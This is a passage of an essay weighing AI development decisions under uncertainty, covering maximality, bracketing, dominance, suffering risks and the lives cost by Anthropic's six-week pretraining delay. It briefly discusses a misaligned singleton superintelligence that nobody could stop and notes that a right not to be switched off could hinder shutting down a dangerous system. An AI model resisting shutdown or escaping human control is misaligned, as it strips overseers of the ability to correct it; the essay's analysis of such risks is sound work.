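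The same method applies to the AI project, which is certain to produce cures worth 10¹⁰ QALYs and could lead to either of two extreme futures, worth 10³⁰ and −10³⁰ QALYs. Here the extremes have ordinary probabilities, but these are given only as ranges. Not building the AI has a value of zero.

| Chance of good extreme | Chance of bad extreme | Expected value of building (QALYs) | Maximality permits |
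|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 1 in 15,000 to 1% | −9 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ | Either choice |
| 1.5% to 2% | 1 in 15,000 to 1% | 5 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ | Only building |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.6% to 1% | −9 × 10²⁷ to −1 × 10²⁷ | Only refusing |

The first row does not show a tie between building and refusing, because a cure for one more disease would break a tie in favor of building. Even a hundred times as many cures would hardly move either end of the range, and maximality would still permit both choices.

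Overlapping ranges don't always lead to this result, because the two chances may rise and fall together. Suppose both extremes require digital minds with feelings, and the chance that such minds are possible is between 10 and 90 per cent. If they are possible, the good extreme has a 2 per cent chance and the bad one 1 per cent. The overall ranges of 0.2 to 1.8 per cent and 0.1 to 0.9 per cent overlap, but the good extreme is always twice as likely, so building always has the higher expected value. For someone who needs more than two units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering, refusing always has the higher expected value.

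Other rules for ranges do give an answer in the first row. A cautious rule ranks options by their lowest expected value and favors not building, while a bold rule ranks them by their highest and favors building. Bostrom rejects maximin, a relative of the cautious rule that picks the action with the best worst outcome. He argues that it implies we should all party as if there were no tomorrow, because it assumes that extinction is coming anyway. Sotala and Gloor reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so maximin would favor avoiding those. Their reply works only if some available action rules out the worst outcome, because if torment remains possible whatever we do, every action has the same worst outcome. The cautious rule can still compare how likely torment might be with and without a launch, but that requires upper limits on the probabilities, and nobody can measure those limits.

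In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen argues that maximality is plausible and conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed. Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that reasonable ranges of probabilities are wide enough to cause this conflict for AI. They don't think any sensible probability implies that work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100.

Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident, because well-meant efforts can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and invite a first strike, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a bioweapon. There are also many ways the future could go that nobody has thought of, and there is no principled way to assign them a probability.

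The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that some events in the near future, such as the arrival of an AI that locks in its goals, could fix conditions for a very long time. We would then need to predict only how our actions affect that event and what it would lock in. Forecasting decades ahead is much easier than forecasting a billion years ahead, but it can still be too hard. For example, researchers disagree about whether partial progress in alignment makes extreme suffering more or less likely.

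### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would still buy the bednets, because they know that a bednet can save a child and have no idea what a slightly larger population will do in 500 years. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this reaction into a rule they call "bracketing". The donor sets aside anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then chooses the option that is better for the rest. With the future set aside, the comparison favors the bednets by 10 to 1.

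One version, "bottom-up" bracketing, considers each person separately, which can go badly wrong. Suppose exactly one of two patients, Ben and Chris, has a certain gene, and there is no evidence about which. Drug A gives ten years of life to whichever man has the gene and one year to a third patient, Ann. Drug B gives 20 years to the man without it and nothing to Ann. Whoever has the gene, B adds 20 years in total and A only 11. But nobody can say which drug is better for Ben, or which is better for Chris. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets both men aside and picks A because it is better for Ann.

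"Top-down" bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups for which one option is clearly better. B is clearly better for the three patients together, so this method selects B. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a forum post, defends the bottom-up version because the reasons for helping come from individual people, so we should look at each person's prospects before adding anything up. That principle is attractive, but a certain loss of nine years is a strong reason against following it.

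Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose policy X gives Ann 2 units, Y gives her 1 and Z gives her nothing. Depending on some unknown fact, Ben gets either 2 or 10 units from X, 20 or 2 from Y, and 10 or 20 from Z. Ben's interests are unclear between X and Y and between Y and Z, so Ann's interests decide both comparisons, putting X above Y and Y above Z. But Z ranks above X, because it gives the two of them more in total either way (10 against 4, or 20 against 12). Someone who followed these rankings one at a time could pay for each trade and end up with the policy they started with.

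Kollin and colleagues answer by first ruling out any plan that is worse than another on the full set of probabilities, then comparing the remaining plans as wholes. They admit that their rule may not always recommend gathering information when it should. This is a serious gap for AI, because research on whether computers can suffer might let people judge an effect that nobody can judge now.

Bracketing seems to remove both extremes from the decision about the AI project and leave the cures, and Kollin and colleagues conclude that it generally favours helping people in the near term. But the result depends on how we divide up the future. If we count the far future as one block, we can't tell whether building is better for it, so we set it aside. If we count each being separately, building is clearly worse for minds that would exist only to be tormented, provided such a life is worse than never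 existing, and clearly better for minds that would exist only in paradise. We then can't set aside either group, and together they bring back the original uncertainty, so neither version of bracketing gives an answer. In a footnote, Kollin and colleagues touch on this problem and suggest using regions of space and time instead of people. That gives an answer, but it is hard to see why the choice between regions and people should determine whether torment counts.

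Bracketing also does not remove the danger to people now alive, who might die or suffer soon after a failed launch. That risk still has to be weighed against the cures.

### Options that are better in every case

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. A decision-maker can choose the dominant option without knowing how likely the extremes are, because no set of probabilities can make it the worse of the two.

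Strict dominance is rare, since nearly every option makes something worse. An option passes a weaker test if its harm is small and measurable, and we know it makes the bad extreme less likely without making the good one less likely. Suppose a safeguard loses 10⁸ QALYs but lowers the chance of the −10³⁰ QALY future by one in a million. The expected gain is 10²⁴ QALYs whether that chance was originally one in 15,000 or 1 per cent. We don't need to know the size of the risk here, as long as we know which way the safeguard moves it.

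Superintelligence fails both tests, and so does refusing to build it. Sotala and Gloor argue that it could cause astronomical suffering or prevent it. A superintelligence might become a "singleton", a single decision-maker with nobody above it. It could stop cruel rulers and enforce bargains that competition now prevents. For example, nearly everyone would gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first. But if the singleton had the wrong goals, nobody could stop it.

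Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend looking for measures that reduce extinction risk, the risk of astronomical suffering, or both, without raising either. People with very different values could agree on such measures. But Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) emphasises that reducing one risk can raise another.

A good example is a fallback goal, a simpler goal that would take over if an AI's main goal failed certain safety criteria. The fallback might be to buy time for people to fix the problem. Having a fallback would do almost no harm if the main goal worked, although a false alarm could lead to a mediocre future instead of an excellent one. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering and there were several superintelligences, a rival could create suffering to force concessions. Rivals would have less to threaten if the AI were only trying to buy time.

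Medical AI does well if it is narrow, able to design a drug but not to run a company or build its own successor. The cures create few new dangers, although Knutsson mentions that a healthier person might do more harm, for instance by working productively on a dangerous technology. A more worrying possibility is that someone uses the same biological tools to design a pathogen. If such misuse is controlled, adding narrow tools to today's research comes close to dominating research without them.

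Putting narrow tools ahead of general systems is a different choice, because it means holding the general systems back. In the earlier estimates, speeding up drug design alone was worth about 4.9 billion healthy years, and compressing 50 years of medical progress into five was worth 31.5 billion. If the second estimate is right and general systems are never built, using only narrow tools would forgo about 27 billion healthy years.

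Some protections for digital minds would do little harm if computers feel nothing, and could prevent enormous harm if they can suffer. Sotala and Gloor want research into which algorithms can suffer, so that designers can avoid them. A sadist could misuse the results, but people trying to prevent accidental suffering probably need them more than a sadist does. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests promoting norms against taking risks of immense suffering, which would help later generations who know more about the dangers. Other protections would be much riskier. A right not to be switched off, for example, could reduce one kind of suffering but make a loss of control more likely, because it might stop people from shutting down a dangerous system.

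Pausing AI development isn't the better choice in every case, since people die while they wait for cures. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Preparing to pause in this way does far less harm than pausing, because the tools delay no cure until somebody uses them. One comment published with the statement warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

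### What a six-week delay costs

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

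The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The model's median estimate is a delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer.

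Amodei can't regard even a short delay as free. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. At 170,000 deaths a day, a delay of 2.5 days in ending all death would cost 425,000 lives. This is the most that a delay of that length could cost at today's death rate, and it assumes that:

- superintelligence would end every kind of death, including accidents and murders;
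- the cures would arrive late by as many days as the dangerous capabilities;
- no rival would deliver the same cures on the original date;
- the launch would succeed.

A slow roll-out would not by itself reduce the number of healthy years lost to a delay. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect a long gap between human-level AI and large changes in the physical world. But the length of that gap does not affect the total loss if the whole schedule moves back by 2.5 days. The loss would be smaller if the cures were less complete, falling to 9.6 million healthy years if AI removed only half of today's disease burden (0.5 × 2.80 billion × 2.5 ÷ 365).

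To offset the 425,000 lives lost by waiting, the delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people by about one in 19,500 (425,000 ÷ 8.3 billion), or 0.005 percentage points. If the launch had a 20 per cent chance of failing anyway, 0.004 points would be enough, because some of those who died waiting would also have died without the delay.

Longer delays need much larger reductions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study a different measure, in which a company waits before using each new model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The last row of the table assumes superintelligence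 would otherwise arrive in 2030.

| Measure | Delay in superintelligence or dangerous capabilities | Most lives it could cost | Fall in extinction risk that would repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay (Lifland) | 2.5 days | 425,000 | 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait for each model (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait for each model (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
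| No superintelligence until 2040 | 10 years | 620 million | 7.5 points |

Whether 2.5 days could lower the risk by 0.005 percentage points depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, 2.5 more days lower it by about 0.014 points, nearly three times what is needed. If research removes only a hundredth each year, they lower it by 0.0014 points, which is not enough. Bostrom's optimal pauses come from models in which waiting does more harm, because 2.5 per cent of people die each year instead of today's 0.75 per cent. Anthropic's delay might also achieve more than 2.5 ordinary days of research, because it gives the company six weeks to secure a particular model before anyone can steal it.

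The possibility of an outcome worse than death makes the delay easier to justify. If lasting torment for everyone would be 100 times as bad as a successful launch would be good, the delay needs to shift only about a one-in-two-million probability from torment to success. If future generations count too, then even with Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives, the delay needs to reduce extinction risk by only about one in 24 billion. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the delay makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and very little on the lives lost to waiting.

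The delay could make extinction more likely if a less careful rival took the lead. Suppose the evidence shows only that the delay would change the risk of extinction by an amount between an increase of one in 10,000 and a decrease of one in 1,000. Counting only people now alive, and including the 425,000 deaths, the expected result ranges from 1.3 million deaths to 7.9 million lives saved. Maximality would permit Anthropic to delay or not. The bad end of that range is hard to believe if Lifland's estimate is right, though, because falling two or three days behind gives a company's rivals very little advantage.

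The same estimate supports critics who think the delay is too short to do much good. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's proposals would slow the car only to 85, when it needs to stop. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

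Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train, test and restrain their systems. If he is right, the length of a delay matters less than what Anthropic does during it. A six-week delay that left the weights no safer would result in up to 425,000 deaths without saving any lives in return.
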